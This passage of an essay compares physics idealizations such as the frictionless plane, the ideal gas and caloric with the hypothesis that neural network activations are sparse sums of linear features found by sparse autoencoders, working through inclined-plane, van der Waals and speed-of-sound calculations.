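# Why some idealizations in physics were kept and others abandoned, and what that suggests about linear features in neural networks

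## Idealizations, false posits and linear features: what is being compared

Physicists know that many of the statements they use every day are false. Introductory courses begin with frictionless planes and gases whose molecules never attract one another, and working physicists and engineers still use both in calculations. By contrast, many chemists in the late eighteenth century held that heat was a fluid called caloric, and in 1913 Niels Bohr described the electron in a hydrogen atom as a particle travelling round the nucleus on a definite orbit. Both ideas gave correct numbers for a time, but physicists later replaced them with theories that contain neither the fluid nor the orbit. Philosophers of science still disagree about why some false statements stay in use and others do not.

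A similar question now arises about neural networks. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, often describe a network's internal activity as a sum of a few "features", each with its own direction. The errors in this description may resemble the error that comes from ignoring friction, or they may be a sign that the features, like caloric, do not exist.

### Kinds of false statement

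The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* uses an ice rink as a simple example of idealization. We can treat the ice as frictionless when calculating how far a puck slides in the first second after a push, although real ice has a little friction. Suppose the puck leaves the stick at 10 metres per second and the coefficient of friction is 0.02. The frictionless calculation gives 10 metres for the first second, and the true distance is 9.9 metres. But the same assumption is useless for calculating where the puck stops, because it would never stop on frictionless ice. On a long enough sheet of real ice, it would stop after about 250 metres.

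An idealization is a false assumption about a real system that people use because it makes the system easier to describe or explain. They may know from the start that it is false, or find out later. The frictionless rink also has a correction parameter, a quantity that the idealization sets to zero or infinity and that physicists can restore to its real value. Ladyman's *Idealization* describes how a physicist can start from a perfectly smooth plane and reintroduce a friction coefficient to make the model more accurate.

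Many authors use "idealization" and "approximation" interchangeably. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates them by what they refer to. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization brings in another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the real one inexactly. His example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium such as air. With g for the acceleration due to gravity and k for a friction coefficient, the speed v changes at the rate g − kv, and the solution is

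v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small, the first term, v = gt, describes the early part of the fall almost exactly. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared and k at 0.01 per second, it overstates the speed by about half a per cent after one second and by about 5 per cent after ten. Used this way, v = gt is an approximation, because it describes the real falling body inexactly. It becomes an idealization when someone introduces an imaginary body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly true, and uses that body to reason about the real one.

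A formula can work well even if there is no simpler system that it describes exactly. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which shrinks towards zero as the radius r grows, so zero is a fair approximation for an enormous sphere. But no infinite sphere exists whose ratio is exactly zero, because all its points would have to lie infinitely far from the centre, and space has no such points.

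Norton reserves the word "idealization" for the second system. Other writers also use it for the false assumption that picks out that system, such as "the ice has no friction". Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, finds only small differences between saying that a scientist gives a literally false description of a real thing and saying that the scientist specifies an imaginary thing that resembles it.

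In Godfrey-Smith's terms, an abstract description omits a great deal but is still literally true, whereas an idealized one gives things features that they lack. Roman Frigg, quoted in Stuart and Kozlov's *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (2024), draws the same distinction between omitting a property and distorting it. Astronomers who compute only the planets' positions over time omit the planets' other properties, but if they also treat the planets as perfect spheres, they distort their shape. Godfrey-Smith points out that this distinction is harder to keep in mathematics than in words. A lecturer may claim only to be leaving friction out, but an equation of motion with no friction term describes an object on which no friction acts.

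"Heat is a fluid" is false in a different way from "ice has no friction", which misdescribes something that exists. The fluid, caloric, was a posit, a thing or property that a theory says exists. On the usual view, the caloric theory failed at a more basic level because caloric does not exist. Norton notes that this verdict is open to dispute. A realist, someone who thinks that successful theories describe the world at least roughly as it is, can hold that "caloric" referred to what is now called heat, within the limited range of situations where heat and work do not convert into each other. Caloric is then a sort of idealization itself, and the contrast with the frictionless plane is less sharp.

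Physicists may keep a false but useful statement as a limiting case, as they did with the ideal gas. The van der Waals equation, a more realistic law for gases, has one constant for the attraction between molecules and one for the space they occupy, and it becomes the ideal gas law as both constants go to zero. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, treat this as a standard way of checking an idealization, because it also shows the conditions, low pressure and high temperature, under which the false assumptions do little harm. Or physicists may replace the statement with an account that has different contents, as they did with the fluid theory of heat. Some of the old equations may survive such a change even though physicists no longer believe in the thing those equations were supposed to describe.

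A single model can contain some assumptions that physicists keep as approximations and others that they abandon. Luo and Chua list several assumptions in Bohr's 1913 model of the atom: the nucleus stays at rest, the electron moves slowly enough for Newton's mechanics, and it follows a definite orbit without radiating. Within a few years Arnold Sommerfeld had replaced the Newtonian motion with relativistic motion. His extended theory gave finer detail in the spectrum of hydrogen and reduced to Bohr's for electrons much slower than light. The definite orbit had no such successor, and the quantum mechanics of the 1920s dropped it. It would therefore be a mistake to classify the whole Bohr model as either an idealization or a false theory.

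There is no agreed rule for deciding in advance whether a new idealization is legitimate. Ladyman finds it unclear what distinguishes legitimate idealizations from outright falsehoods. In his example, perfectly reversible engines are accepted in thermodynamics textbooks, while a machine whose only effect is to turn heat entirely into work is rejected, though neither can be built. Appealing to the laws of nature doesn't clearly settle the question, even if only the second machine breaks one, because the laws themselves contain idealizations and it is surely no accident that every real piston has friction. A later section covers the rival proposals for a rule.

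### Activations, linear features and superposition

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a picture, in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. If the list has 1,000 numbers, the activation is a point, or equivalently an arrow from the origin, in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers look for meaningful directions in the space instead. A linear feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that the network represents by a fixed direction. The feature's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction.

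The idea predicts that the activation for a combination of things should be roughly the sum of the activations for each thing alone. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *From superposition to sparse codes* with three generated pictures: an elephant, a pink ball, and an elephant with a pink ball. They added an image network's activations for the elephant and for the ball, and found that the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation for the combined picture. In ten further examples, the match was reliably closer than a baseline, the similarity between the activations for the two separate pictures. Adding the raw pixels instead did no better than the baseline, so the network's processing had made the pictures' contents additive. However, ten examples in one network are weak evidence for a general claim, and a sum close to the combined activation may still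 miss part of it.

The general claim is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, define it as follows: a layer satisfies the hypothesis, for a given set of properties of the input, if there are fixed directions such that

activation ≈ (strength of property 1 × direction 1) + (strength of property 2 × direction 2) + …

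for the inputs that the network typically receives. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, write the same hypothesis with an equals sign. In Norton's terms the version with "≈" is an approximation, an inexact statement about the real network. The exact version, if real activations do not quite obey it, is true only of an imaginary network that resembles the real one.

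Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so a layer with 5,000 features must give some of them overlapping directions. Measuring the activation along one direction then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. This is called interference. It does less harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues accordingly require, for superposition, that the directions overlap and that a single procedure can recover every feature's strength to within a stated tolerance.

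### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody hands the researcher a list of a trained network's features. The usual tool for estimating one is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. For an activation h it gives

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + r

Here b is a bias, a vector that is the same for every input; d₁ to dₙ are the directions in the dictionary; f₁ to fₙ are their strengths, nearly all of them zero for any given input; and r is the residual, the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce. An encoder computes the strengths by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding its own bias and applying a simple rule, such as setting negative results to zero.

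"Residual" has a parallel meaning in physics, where Luo and Chua use it for the part of a phenomenon that known causes don't explain. The error in a planet's predicted position is an example. In both uses, the residual depends on which model of the phenomenon is used.

Training adjusts the dictionary, the encoder and the biases so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

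loss = (length of r)² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The penalty is commonly the sum of the strengths or the number of nonzero strengths, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Lee and colleagues add a term that keeps directions from falling out of use. Some designs have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest strengths for each input.

The penalty is essential, as a small example shows. Shi and colleagues place three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, so that three features share two dimensions. The directions can be (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Suppose the bias is zero and only feature 1 is present, with strength 2. The activation is then (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative numbers to zero gives (2, 0, 0), which matches the true feature strengths exactly.

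But other strengths give the same activation. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths changes nothing, and (3, 1, 1) and (7, 5, 5) give the same activation as (2, 0, 0). In general, if a dictionary spans the space and has more directions than dimensions, every activation can be written as a weighted sum of those directions in infinitely many ways. Saying only that activations are sums of directions therefore rules out almost nothing. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, it is 2 for (2, 0, 0), 5 for (3, 1, 1) and 17 for (7, 5, 5), so the loss is lowest for (2, 0, 0). The hypothesis is informative because it also claims that the sums are sparse and that the strengths track properties of the input.

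The same plane also shows several ways in which a residual can arise:

- **From the penalty.** With λ at 0.1, the loss for the activation (2, 0) is smallest when the strength is 1.95 instead of 2, since the small error costs less than the saving in the penalty. Lee and colleagues mention this shrinkage as the reason why some later designs count non-zero strengths instead of adding them up.
- **From the encoder.** If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, measuring along the three directions and removing negatives gives (½, ½, 0), and half the length of the activation goes missing. A slower search for the sparsest exact answer would find (1, 1, 0).
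- **From the plane itself.** If all three features are present with equal strength, the activation is zero, exactly as when none is present, and no method can tell the two cases apart. The sum then leaves no residual at all, although the answer is wrong.

So a large residual does not prove that a network's activity departs from a sparse sum, and a small one does not prove that the recovered features are the network's own. Shi and colleagues ask for different evidence for each of three claims: that a method can read a feature's strength from the activation, that it has found the right direction, and that the network uses the feature.

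### The question

Is "the network's activity is a sparse sum of linear features" more like "the gas molecules do not interact" or more like "heat is a fluid"?

On the gas reading, the statement is false in some respect that researchers can identify and correct. The sparse sum would set something to zero, perhaps an interaction between two features or a bend in what the hypothesis treats as a straight direction. Restoring it would shrink the residual and keep the features, much as van der Waals's constants correct the ideal gas law while still treating gases as made of molecules. On the caloric reading, a better account of the same activations would replace the features with something else, and they would turn out to be products of the method that found them. Godfrey-Smith describes how people can make that error without false data. They summarize a complicated system, find the summary useful,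 and begin to treat it as a separate thing with its own causal powers. A direction in a dictionary summarizes many activations, so people could make this mistake about it, but that alone is no evidence that anyone has.

No published work appears to compare the physics cases with sparse features point by point, so any answer is an inference from two separate literatures. The answer may also differ between assumptions, because the claim about linear features in networks, like Bohr's model of the atom, combines several: each feature keeps one direction, contributions add, few features are present at a time, and there is a definite list of features to find. Researchers could correct the first three as Sommerfeld corrected the electron's motion, but if the fourth is false, no such correction will be available.

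## The frictionless plane and the ideal gas, 1638–1901

Galileo Galilei published his law of falling bodies in 1638 and conceded in the same book that no real projectile or falling stone would obey it exactly. By contrast, most people who used the gas law before the 1840s seem to have thought it was exact, until better measurements showed that it was not. Physicists kept both laws, so they don't have to know from the outset that a law is false in order to keep it. The later corrections to each law are a better place to look for the reason.

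### Galileo's ramp

A stone dropped from seven metres lands in about 1.2 seconds, too quickly for Galileo's clocks to time, so he slowed the motion by rolling balls down a gentle slope. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo in the dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638), describes a board about 12 cubits long with a smooth groove cut along its edge and lined with polished parchment. One end stood one or two cubits higher than the other. While a hard bronze ball rolled down the groove, water ran from a large vessel through a thin pipe into a glass, and the weight of the water gave the time.

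According to Galileo's law, the distance a body covers from rest grows as the square of the time. The ball should therefore cover a quarter of the board in half the time it needs for the whole, and Salviati says that it did. He reports a hundred repetitions, with other fractions of the length and other slopes, and timings that never differed by more than a tenth of a pulse-beat. If the Florentine cubit was 58 centimetres, the board was about 7 metres long and the ball needed about 5 seconds on the gentler slope. A tenth of a pulse-beat is an error of roughly 2 per cent of that time.

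Some historians have doubted this report. According to the publisher UMA Editorial's foreword to a book about the ramp, Alexandre Koyré was the first to suggest that Galileo had not done all the experiments he described. The book's author repeated the ramp experiment and holds that Galileo did perform it. There is also manuscript evidence. According to *How long is Galileo's punctus* (2005), the historian Stillman Drake read one of Galileo's working sheets as a list of a ball's positions after eight equal intervals of time, on a slope he took to be 1.7 degrees.

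### What Galileo set aside

Galileo's theory of the ramp needs one further assumption, that a ball's speed at the bottom depends only on its starting height, not on the steepness of the slope. Sagredo accepts this provided the plane is hard and smooth, the ball is perfectly round and there is no resistance. Salviati supports it with a pendulum. A lead bullet on a thread swings up almost to the height from which it fell, even when a nail catches the thread and forces the bullet into a tighter arc. Salviati attributes the slight shortfall to the air and the thread.

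Later in *Two New Sciences*, Galileo derives the path of a projectile by combining a constant horizontal speed with a fall proportional to the square of the time, which gives a parabola. Simplicio and Sagredo object that a flat plane is not everywhere equally far from the Earth's centre, that bodies fall along lines that converge on that centre, and that air slows everything. Salviati grants all of this. Coniglione (2016), in *Galileo and Contemporary Epistemology*, uses the passage to argue that Galileo started from assumptions he knew to be false and added corrections afterwards.

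Salviati treats the Earth's curvature and air resistance differently. He can estimate that the curvature hardly changes the parabola, because cannon shots never exceed four miles and the Earth's centre is some thousands of miles away. Air resistance varies with the shape, weight and speed of the projectile, and he thinks it cannot be described exactly. He therefore proposes to prove the theorems for the case of no resistance and apply them "with such limitations as experience will teach". The gunner can reduce the air's effect by choosing dense, round shot.

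Galileo badly underestimated air resistance. Salviati says that if a lead ball and an oak ball of the same size fall 150 or 200 cubits, the gap between them is less than a hundredth of the drop. For balls 10 centimetres across, the usual modern drag formula puts the oak ball more than 10 metres behind when the lead one has fallen 100 metres. Salviati also says that a pendulum released from 80 degrees keeps exact time with one released from 5 degrees over hundreds of swings, and infers that air hinders fast motion no more, in proportion, than slow motion. But the wide pendulum takes about 14 per cent longer than the narrow one over its first swings, even in a vacuum.

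Galileo's successors also neglected air resistance. Whewell, in his nineteenth-century history of the sciences, describes how Anderson in 1674 and Blondel in 1683 applied the parabola to gunnery, although air resistance changes the curve entirely. The facts did not verify the theory of projectiles until around 1740, when Benjamin Robins experimented on artillery and mathematicians calculated the path with resistance included. Fowler's teaching notes, *Galileo on Projectiles*, credit Galileo with a modern attitude because he saw that an inexact result is usable if one knows how large the errors are. He was right about this, although his own numbers were wrong. The idealization survived because other people could measure the drag and include it in the calculation.

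### Why he thought the hindrances separable

In 1600 it was not obvious that there was a definite way a body would move without friction. Van Dyck (2018), in *Idealization and Galileo's Proto-Inertial Principle*, contrasts Galileo with Simon Stevin, a Flemish mathematician who published on the inclined plane in 1586. Stevin used false statements about balances to teach true ones, because he could point to a real object that nearly fit the false ones. A careful craftsman can build a balance that rests in any position, which shows that a body really has a centre of gravity. Stevin knew of no comparable object for motion. He held that a moving body's impediments are inseparable from it, and he never said how a body would move without them.

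The young Galileo was less cautious. In a manuscript of 1589–92 he assumed that unhindered bodies fall at constant speeds, each determined by something like the body's specific weight. No experiment came close to showing this, and he later dropped the assumption. In the same manuscript he asked whether a perfect sphere rotating about the centre of the universe would turn forever, but he did not answer the question.

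Van Dyck thinks the time-squared result let Galileo work out what a body would do on a level surface with no hindrance, which nobody could observe, though he admits his reconstruction fills gaps in the evidence. In 1592 Galileo and his patron Guidobaldo del Monte had thrown an inked ball across a sloping surface, and its trace looked like a parabola or a hyperbola. On a parabola, the distance down grows as the square of the distance across. If the distance down also grows as the square of the time, the distance across must grow in proportion to the time, so the horizontal speed is constant.

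The philosopher Ernan McMullin gave an influential description of this method. He thought Galileo's insight was to take the causes in a complicated situation one at a time and then combine them. He called the experimental support for the law of fall "asymptotic" because the results approach the law as the experimenter reduces the hindrances (Bakshi 2022, *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*). The measurements from the ramp fit this description only in part.

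### A slope of 30 degrees

Galileo's board sloped at about 5 to 10 degrees, but 30 degrees makes the arithmetic simpler. Write g for the acceleration of free fall, 9.81 metres per second squared, and θ for the angle of the slope. Without friction, only the part of gravity that points along the slope acts on the body:

a = g sin θ = 9.81 × 0.5 = 4.9 m/s²

For a sliding block, friction equals the friction coefficient μ times the force that presses the block against the slope. With μ at 0.1,

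a = g (sin θ − μ cos θ) = 9.81 × (0.5 − 0.087) = 4.1 m/s²

A rolling ball needs a different correction. Friction at the point of contact makes the ball spin, and the spin takes a share of the energy that would otherwise go into moving down the slope. Let f be the friction force on a solid ball of mass m and radius r. Its motion along the slope and its spin obey

ma = mg sin θ − f  and  fr = (2/5)mr² × (a/r)

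The second equation gives f = (2/5)ma, and substituting this into the first gives

a = (5/7) g sin θ = 3.5 m/s²

The ball in this example needs a higher friction coefficient than the block's 0.1 to roll without slipping. Rolling requires a friction force of (2/7)mg sin θ, and friction can be at most μmg cos θ, so μ must be at least (2/7) tan θ, which is 0.165 at 30 degrees. With μ at 0.1, the ball would slip and its centre would accelerate at 4.1 m/s², the same as the block.

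| Body on a 30-degree slope | Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance after 1 s (m) | Distance after 2 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 4.9 | 2.45 | 9.81 |
| Sliding block, μ = 0.1 | 4.1 | 2.03 | 8.11 |
| Rolling solid ball | 3.5 | 1.75 | 7.01 |

In every row the body goes four times as far in two seconds as in one. Friction and spin change the value of the acceleration but leave it constant, so the time-squared law still holds. Galileo compared distances and times as ratios, and the factor of 5/7 due to spin cancels out of a ratio. He could therefore confirm the form of his law without noticing that his balls accelerated more slowly than a frictionless body would. Polishing the groove would not have helped, because a ball loses two-sevenths of the frictionless acceleration unless the surface is so slippery that the ball starts to slide.

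*Rolling and slipping down Galileo's inclined plane* (1996) condenses Galileo's results into one proportionality, in which distance grows as the square of the time multiplied by the ratio of the slope's height to its length. Galileo assumed that this held all the way up to vertical fall. It begins to fail above about 30 degrees, where the height is half the length, because the ball starts to slip. In vertical fall, a body travels 7/5 as far as the proportionality predicts from gentle slopes.

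Galileo came across this error in an unpublished test. He let a ball roll down a gentle slope, deflected it so that it left horizontally, and measured how far it travelled before hitting the floor. It travelled only 0.84 of the distance he expected. A rolling ball reaches the bottom with √(5/7), or 0.845, of the speed of a ball that slides without friction, and the horizontal distance shrinks in the same proportion. Galileo did not appreciate this difference between rolling and frictionless sliding. Later mechanics explained the shortfall without changing the law of fall.

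Air resistance does more damage to the law, because drag grows with speed and the acceleration no longer stays constant. If we use the simple drag law from Norton's falling body, the distance fallen is

d = gt²/2 − gkt³/6 + …

With k at 0.01 per second, the body falls about 474 metres in ten seconds and about 1,836 metres in twenty, which is 3.87 times as far instead of four times. If the fall lasts long enough, the speed levels off, as Salviati says. With drag, the time-squared law is only a limiting case. The ramp kept the balls slow, which kept the drag small.

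### A gas law taken for exact

In 1662 Robert Boyle published measurements of air trapped in the short, closed arm of a J-shaped glass tube. He poured mercury into the long arm and recorded how much the air shrank. When he had squeezed it to a quarter of its volume, the pressure was 117 9/16 inches of mercury, about 0.9 per cent above the 116 1/2 required by exact inverse proportion between pressure and volume. Boyle attributed such differences to the difficulty of the measurements.

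At the start of the nineteenth century Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac found that different gases expand by very nearly the same fraction for each degree of warming. In 1834 the French engineer Émile Clapeyron combined the two results in one equation, pV = R(267 + t), where p is the pressure, V the volume, t the temperature in degrees Celsius and R a constant. The modern figure for Clapeyron's 267 is 273.15. With T for temperature measured from absolute zero, the law for one mole of gas is

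pV = RT

The ideal gas equation first appeared in Clapeyron's paper on the theory of engines, which treated heat as a conserved fluid called caloric. Physicists later gave up the caloric account of gases.

There had already been two quite different explanations of Boyle's law. Isaac Newton showed in 1687 that it follows if a gas consists of particles that repel their nearest neighbours with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them. Suppose the particles sit at a spacing s, so that each pushes with a force c/s, where c is a constant. A wall of unit area has 1/s² particles next to it, and the pressure is

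p = (1/s²) × (c/s) = c/s³

Since s³ is the volume per particle, pressure times volume is constant. Newton left open whether real gases consist of such particles.

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli derived the same law from particles that fly about freely and strike the walls. Take a box of length L and a molecule of mass m moving with speed u along that length. It hits one end wall every 2L/u seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mu each time, so its average force on the wall is mu²/L. For N molecules moving in all directions, u² averages one third of the mean squared speed, and therefore

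p = N × m × (mean squared speed) / 3V

If the mean squared speed depends only on temperature, pV is constant at a fixed temperature. In the simplest version, the ideal gas as Luo and Chua describe it, the molecules are vanishingly small and interact only through elastic collisions.

The two explanations are incompatible, because Newton attributed the pressure entirely to forces between particles that need not move, while Bernoulli attributed it to the particles' motion, with essentially no forces between them in an ideal gas. Bernoulli's contemporaries mostly ignored his theory, and John Herapath (1816) and John James Waterston (1843) had no more success with their versions. It gained ground after August Krönig and Rudolf Clausius revived it in 1856 and 1857. Even around 1900, many physicists considered atoms hypothetical, until Albert Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used the theory in 1905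 and 1906 to make accurate predictions about Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Chemists and engineers kept using the law throughout these disputes.

So Boyle's readers cannot have knowingly accepted the false assumption that molecules do not interact. They were using a measured regularity, and for most of them the only question was how accurately it held. Bernoulli is a partial exception. His formula allowed for the space that the particles take up, and he recovered Boyle's law by setting that space to zero.

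Evidence that the gas laws were inexact built up slowly. César Despretz reported in 1827 that carbon dioxide and some other gases shrink more under pressure than air does. Soon afterwards Pierre Louis Dulong and François Arago compressed air to 27 atmospheres and found no departure from Boyle's law larger than their experimental error. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made far more careful measurements and showed that the law was not exactly true, about two centuries after people had begun to use it. Air, nitrogen and carbon dioxide all shrank more than the law predicts, and hydrogen shrank less. He also found that each gas expands with temperature at its own rate, and that the differences between gases diminish as the gases become thinner. Regnault treated the simple laws as limits that real gases approach as their density falls.

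### Van der Waals's two corrections

Regnault's results did not explain why the law fails. In 1873 Johannes Diderik van der Waals, then a Dutch schoolteacher, proposed two causes in his doctoral thesis. For one mole,

(p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, or p = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

The constant b accounts for the size of the molecules. If they are hard spheres of diameter σ, no two centres can be closer than σ. Each pair therefore excludes a sphere of volume (4/3)πσ³, or (2/3)πσ³ per molecule, which is four times the molecule's own volume. The molecules have only V − b in which to move, so they strike the walls more often and the pressure rises.

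The constant a accounts for the attraction between molecules. Neighbours pull a molecule in the middle of the gas equally in all directions. A molecule near the wall has neighbours only on its inner side, and their pull slows it just before it strikes. The inward pull on each molecule is proportional to the density, and so is the number of molecules arriving at the wall. The attraction therefore lowers the pressure by an amount proportional to the density squared, which for one mole is written a/V².

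Multiplying the equation by V/RT and expanding in powers of 1/V shows how the ideal law returns:

pV/RT = 1 + (b − a/RT)/V + b²/V² + …

As the volume grows, every term after the 1 approaches zero, whatever the values of a and b. This limit is more useful in practice than the one in which a and b go to zero, because an experimenter can thin carbon dioxide by using a larger vessel but cannot switch off the attraction between its molecules.

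The formula also explains Regnault's measurements of hydrogen. The term (b − a/RT) is negative when attraction between molecules matters more than their size, and the gas is then easier to compress than Boyle's law predicts. Hydrogen molecules attract one another so weakly that the term is positive at room temperature, which makes hydrogen harder to compress than the law predicts.

### Carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin

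Handbooks give a as about 3.64 litres² bar per mole² and b as about 0.0427 litres per mole for carbon dioxide. They normally obtain such values from the critical point, the temperature and pressure above which liquid and gas are no longer distinct. Van der Waals's equation implies that

a = 27R²T_c²/(64p_c)  and  b = RT_c/(8p_c)

With the measured critical temperature of 304.1 kelvin and critical pressure of 73.8 bar, these formulas give a = 3.66 and b = 0.0428, close to the handbook figures. The size of the molecule provides a more independent check on b. If b equals (2/3)πσ³ for each molecule, the diameter σ of a carbon dioxide molecule is about 0.32 nanometres, and other methods give a value near 0.33.

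At 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.014 bar for one mole of gas in 24.6 litres. Correcting for the size of the molecules adds about 0.2 per cent, and correcting for the attraction between them subtracts about 0.6 per cent, which leaves 1.010 bar, or 0.4 per cent below ideal. For the same gas in 1 litre at the same temperature, the ideal pressure is 24.9 bar. The size correction raises this to 26.1 bar and the attraction correction lowers it to 22.4 bar, 10 per cent below ideal.

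| Volume of one mole (litres) | Ideal law (bar) | Van der Waals (bar) | Modern measurements (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 | 1.014 | 1.010 | 1.009 |
| 1 | 24.9 | 22.4 | about 22.0 |
| 0.1 | 249 | 71 | about 67, partly liquid |

Van der Waals's equation corrects most of the error in the ideal law. In 1 litre, it gives a pressure 10 per cent below ideal, while the real pressure is about 12 per cent below. The equation is less accurate at the critical point, where it implies that pV/RT equals 3/8, or 0.375, for every gas. The measured value for carbon dioxide is about 0.27. The equation also overestimates the temperature at which the effects of molecular size and attraction cancel in a thin gas. It gives a/(Rb), or about 1,025 kelvin for carbon dioxide, and the measured figure is near 715.

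Van der Waals's equation is still an idealization, though a less severe one than the ideal gas law. Below the critical temperature, it makes the pressure rise over part of the range as the gas expands, which no stable substance does. In 1875 James Clerk Maxwell proposed replacing that stretch of the curve with a flat line at the pressure where liquid and vapour coexist. The equation also treats molecular size inexactly. Excluded regions overlap in a dense gas, so even for perfectly hard spheres the term b²/V² should be (5/8)b²/V².

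Van der Waals's model also predicted condensation, which the ideal gas law cannot, because molecules without attraction or size would never condense, however cold or compressed. His equation describes both gas and liquid and gives a critical temperature. Using Regnault's data, he estimated that temperature for carbon dioxide to within a few degrees of the 31 degrees Celsius that Thomas Andrews had measured. The corrections for attraction and size reduced the error in Boyle's law and also turned out to describe the causes of condensation, which that law did not cover.

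### The virial series

In 1901 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes, who ran a low-temperature laboratory in Leiden, wrote the behaviour of a gas as a series with as many terms as the data required. In its modern form the virial series is

pV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

where B, C and the later coefficients depend on the gas and on its temperature. Experimenters find them by fitting. Van der Waals's equation is the special case in which B is b − a/RT. For carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin that formula gives −0.103 litres per mole and measurement gives about −0.12, which accounts for most of the mismatch in the 1-litre row of the table.

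A series with enough free coefficients can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit alone would say little about molecules. But statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from its molecules, later gave each coefficient a physical meaning. If w(r) is the energy of two molecules at a distance r, N the number of molecules in a mole and k Boltzmann's constant, then

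B = 2πN ∫ (1 − e^(−w(r)/kT)) r² dr

with the integral running over all distances. For hard spheres w is infinite at distances below σ and zero beyond, and B comes out as (2/3)πNσ³, which is van der Waals's b. Adding a weak attraction at longer range contributes a further −a/RT. C depends in the same way on groups of three molecules. Physicists can therefore measure the forces between molecules in other experiments and calculate how far a gas should depart from the ideal law.

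Corrections of this sort fail for some properties of a gas. Physicists who tried to write a gas's viscosity as a similar series in powers of its density found in the 1960s that the later terms become infinite, because repeated collisions within a group of molecules are not independent of one another. They had to use a different kind of expansion.

For pressure, the limit became a tool for measuring temperature. An experimenter measures pV for a gas at several low pressures and extrapolates to zero pressure, where all gases agree. Thermometers that work this way reproduce the absolute temperature scale. Physicists kept the law as the first term of the series but dropped its earliest explanation, Newton's repelling particles. In the molecular account, forces contribute less and less to the pressure as a gas becomes thinner, whereas in Newton's they produce all of it at every density, so no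 choice of B and C turns one account into the other.

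## Caloric, 1780s–1850s

Newton's model of a gas as repelling particles did not explain why the particles repelled one another. By 1800 many chemists and physicists attributed the repulsion to a fluid of heat that surrounded every particle and repelled itself. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier developed the most influential version of this theory in the 1780s, and he and his colleagues named the fluid caloric in 1787. *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) describes Lavoisier's caloric as a weightless fluid that flowed from warmer bodies to colder ones and whose total amount never changed. Its particles repelled one another and attracted the particles of ordinary matter.

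### What the fluid explained

Heating a body added caloric, a fluid that pushed the body's particles apart and made it expand. Cooling removed caloric and let the body shrink. In Laplace's version, as Whewell describes it, each gas particle attracted caloric, which gathered around it. These envelopes of caloric repelled each other, which kept the particles apart and produced the pressure on the container's walls.

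Equal weights of different substances need different amounts of heat for the same rise in temperature. Water takes about thirty times as much as mercury. Calorists said that water had the greater capacity for the fluid, which describes the measurements without explaining them. The idea that caloric is conserved was more useful, because it implied that when hot and cold bodies mix, the cold body gains exactly the heat the hot one loses. Lavoisier and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace relied on this in 1783, when they measured heat by the weight of ice it melted.

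The Scottish chemist Joseph Black heated ice and found that neither the ice nor the meltwater grew warmer until all the ice had melted. Melting a kilogram of ice takes as much heat as warming a kilogram of water from 0 to 80 °C. On the caloric account, the fluid combined with the particles of water in a "latent" form that did not affect a thermometer, and came out again when the water froze. Votsis and Schurz consider this explanation ad hoc, because Black did not say how the fluid and water combined and had no independent evidence that they did. But he was right that the heat could be recovered, and physicists still use the term "latent heat".

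### Newton's speed of sound

The best-known success of the caloric period concerned sound, which travels through air as a series of small compressions and rarefactions. Newton showed in 1687 that its speed v depends on how steeply the pressure p rises as the density ρ increases:

v² = dp/dρ

He used Boyle's law, which makes pressure proportional to density, so dp/dρ is simply p/ρ. For air at 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, p is 101,325 pascals and ρ is 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives

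v = √(101,325/1.293) = 280 m/s

The measured speed is 331 metres per second, so the formula leaves a residual of about 15 per cent. Newton knew that his result was too low, since he had calculated 979 English feet per second and the best experiments of his time gave 1,142. *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn, 1964) traces the attempts to correct it. Newton suggested that solid particles take up a tenth of the distance through air and that sound crosses them instantly, which raised his figure to 1,088. He attributed the remaining difference to water vapour. Eighteenth-century physicists rejected this explanation but had nothing better, and Leonhard Euler admitted in 1759 that nobody had found the cause of the discrepancy.

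By 1802 Laplace had found why Newton's calculation of the speed of sound came out too low, and his protégé Jean-Baptiste Biot published the explanation that year. Newton had relied on Boyle's law, which holds only at constant temperature, but compression warms air. A sound wave compresses the air so briefly that the heat has no time to escape, and the warmer air pushes back harder, which makes the sound travel faster. Physicists call this kind of change, in which no heat enters or leaves, adiabatic.

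The corrected formula follows from a short calculation, which Finn gives in a slightly different form. Suppose that a small change dV in the volume of some air and a small change dp in its pressure together require the heat

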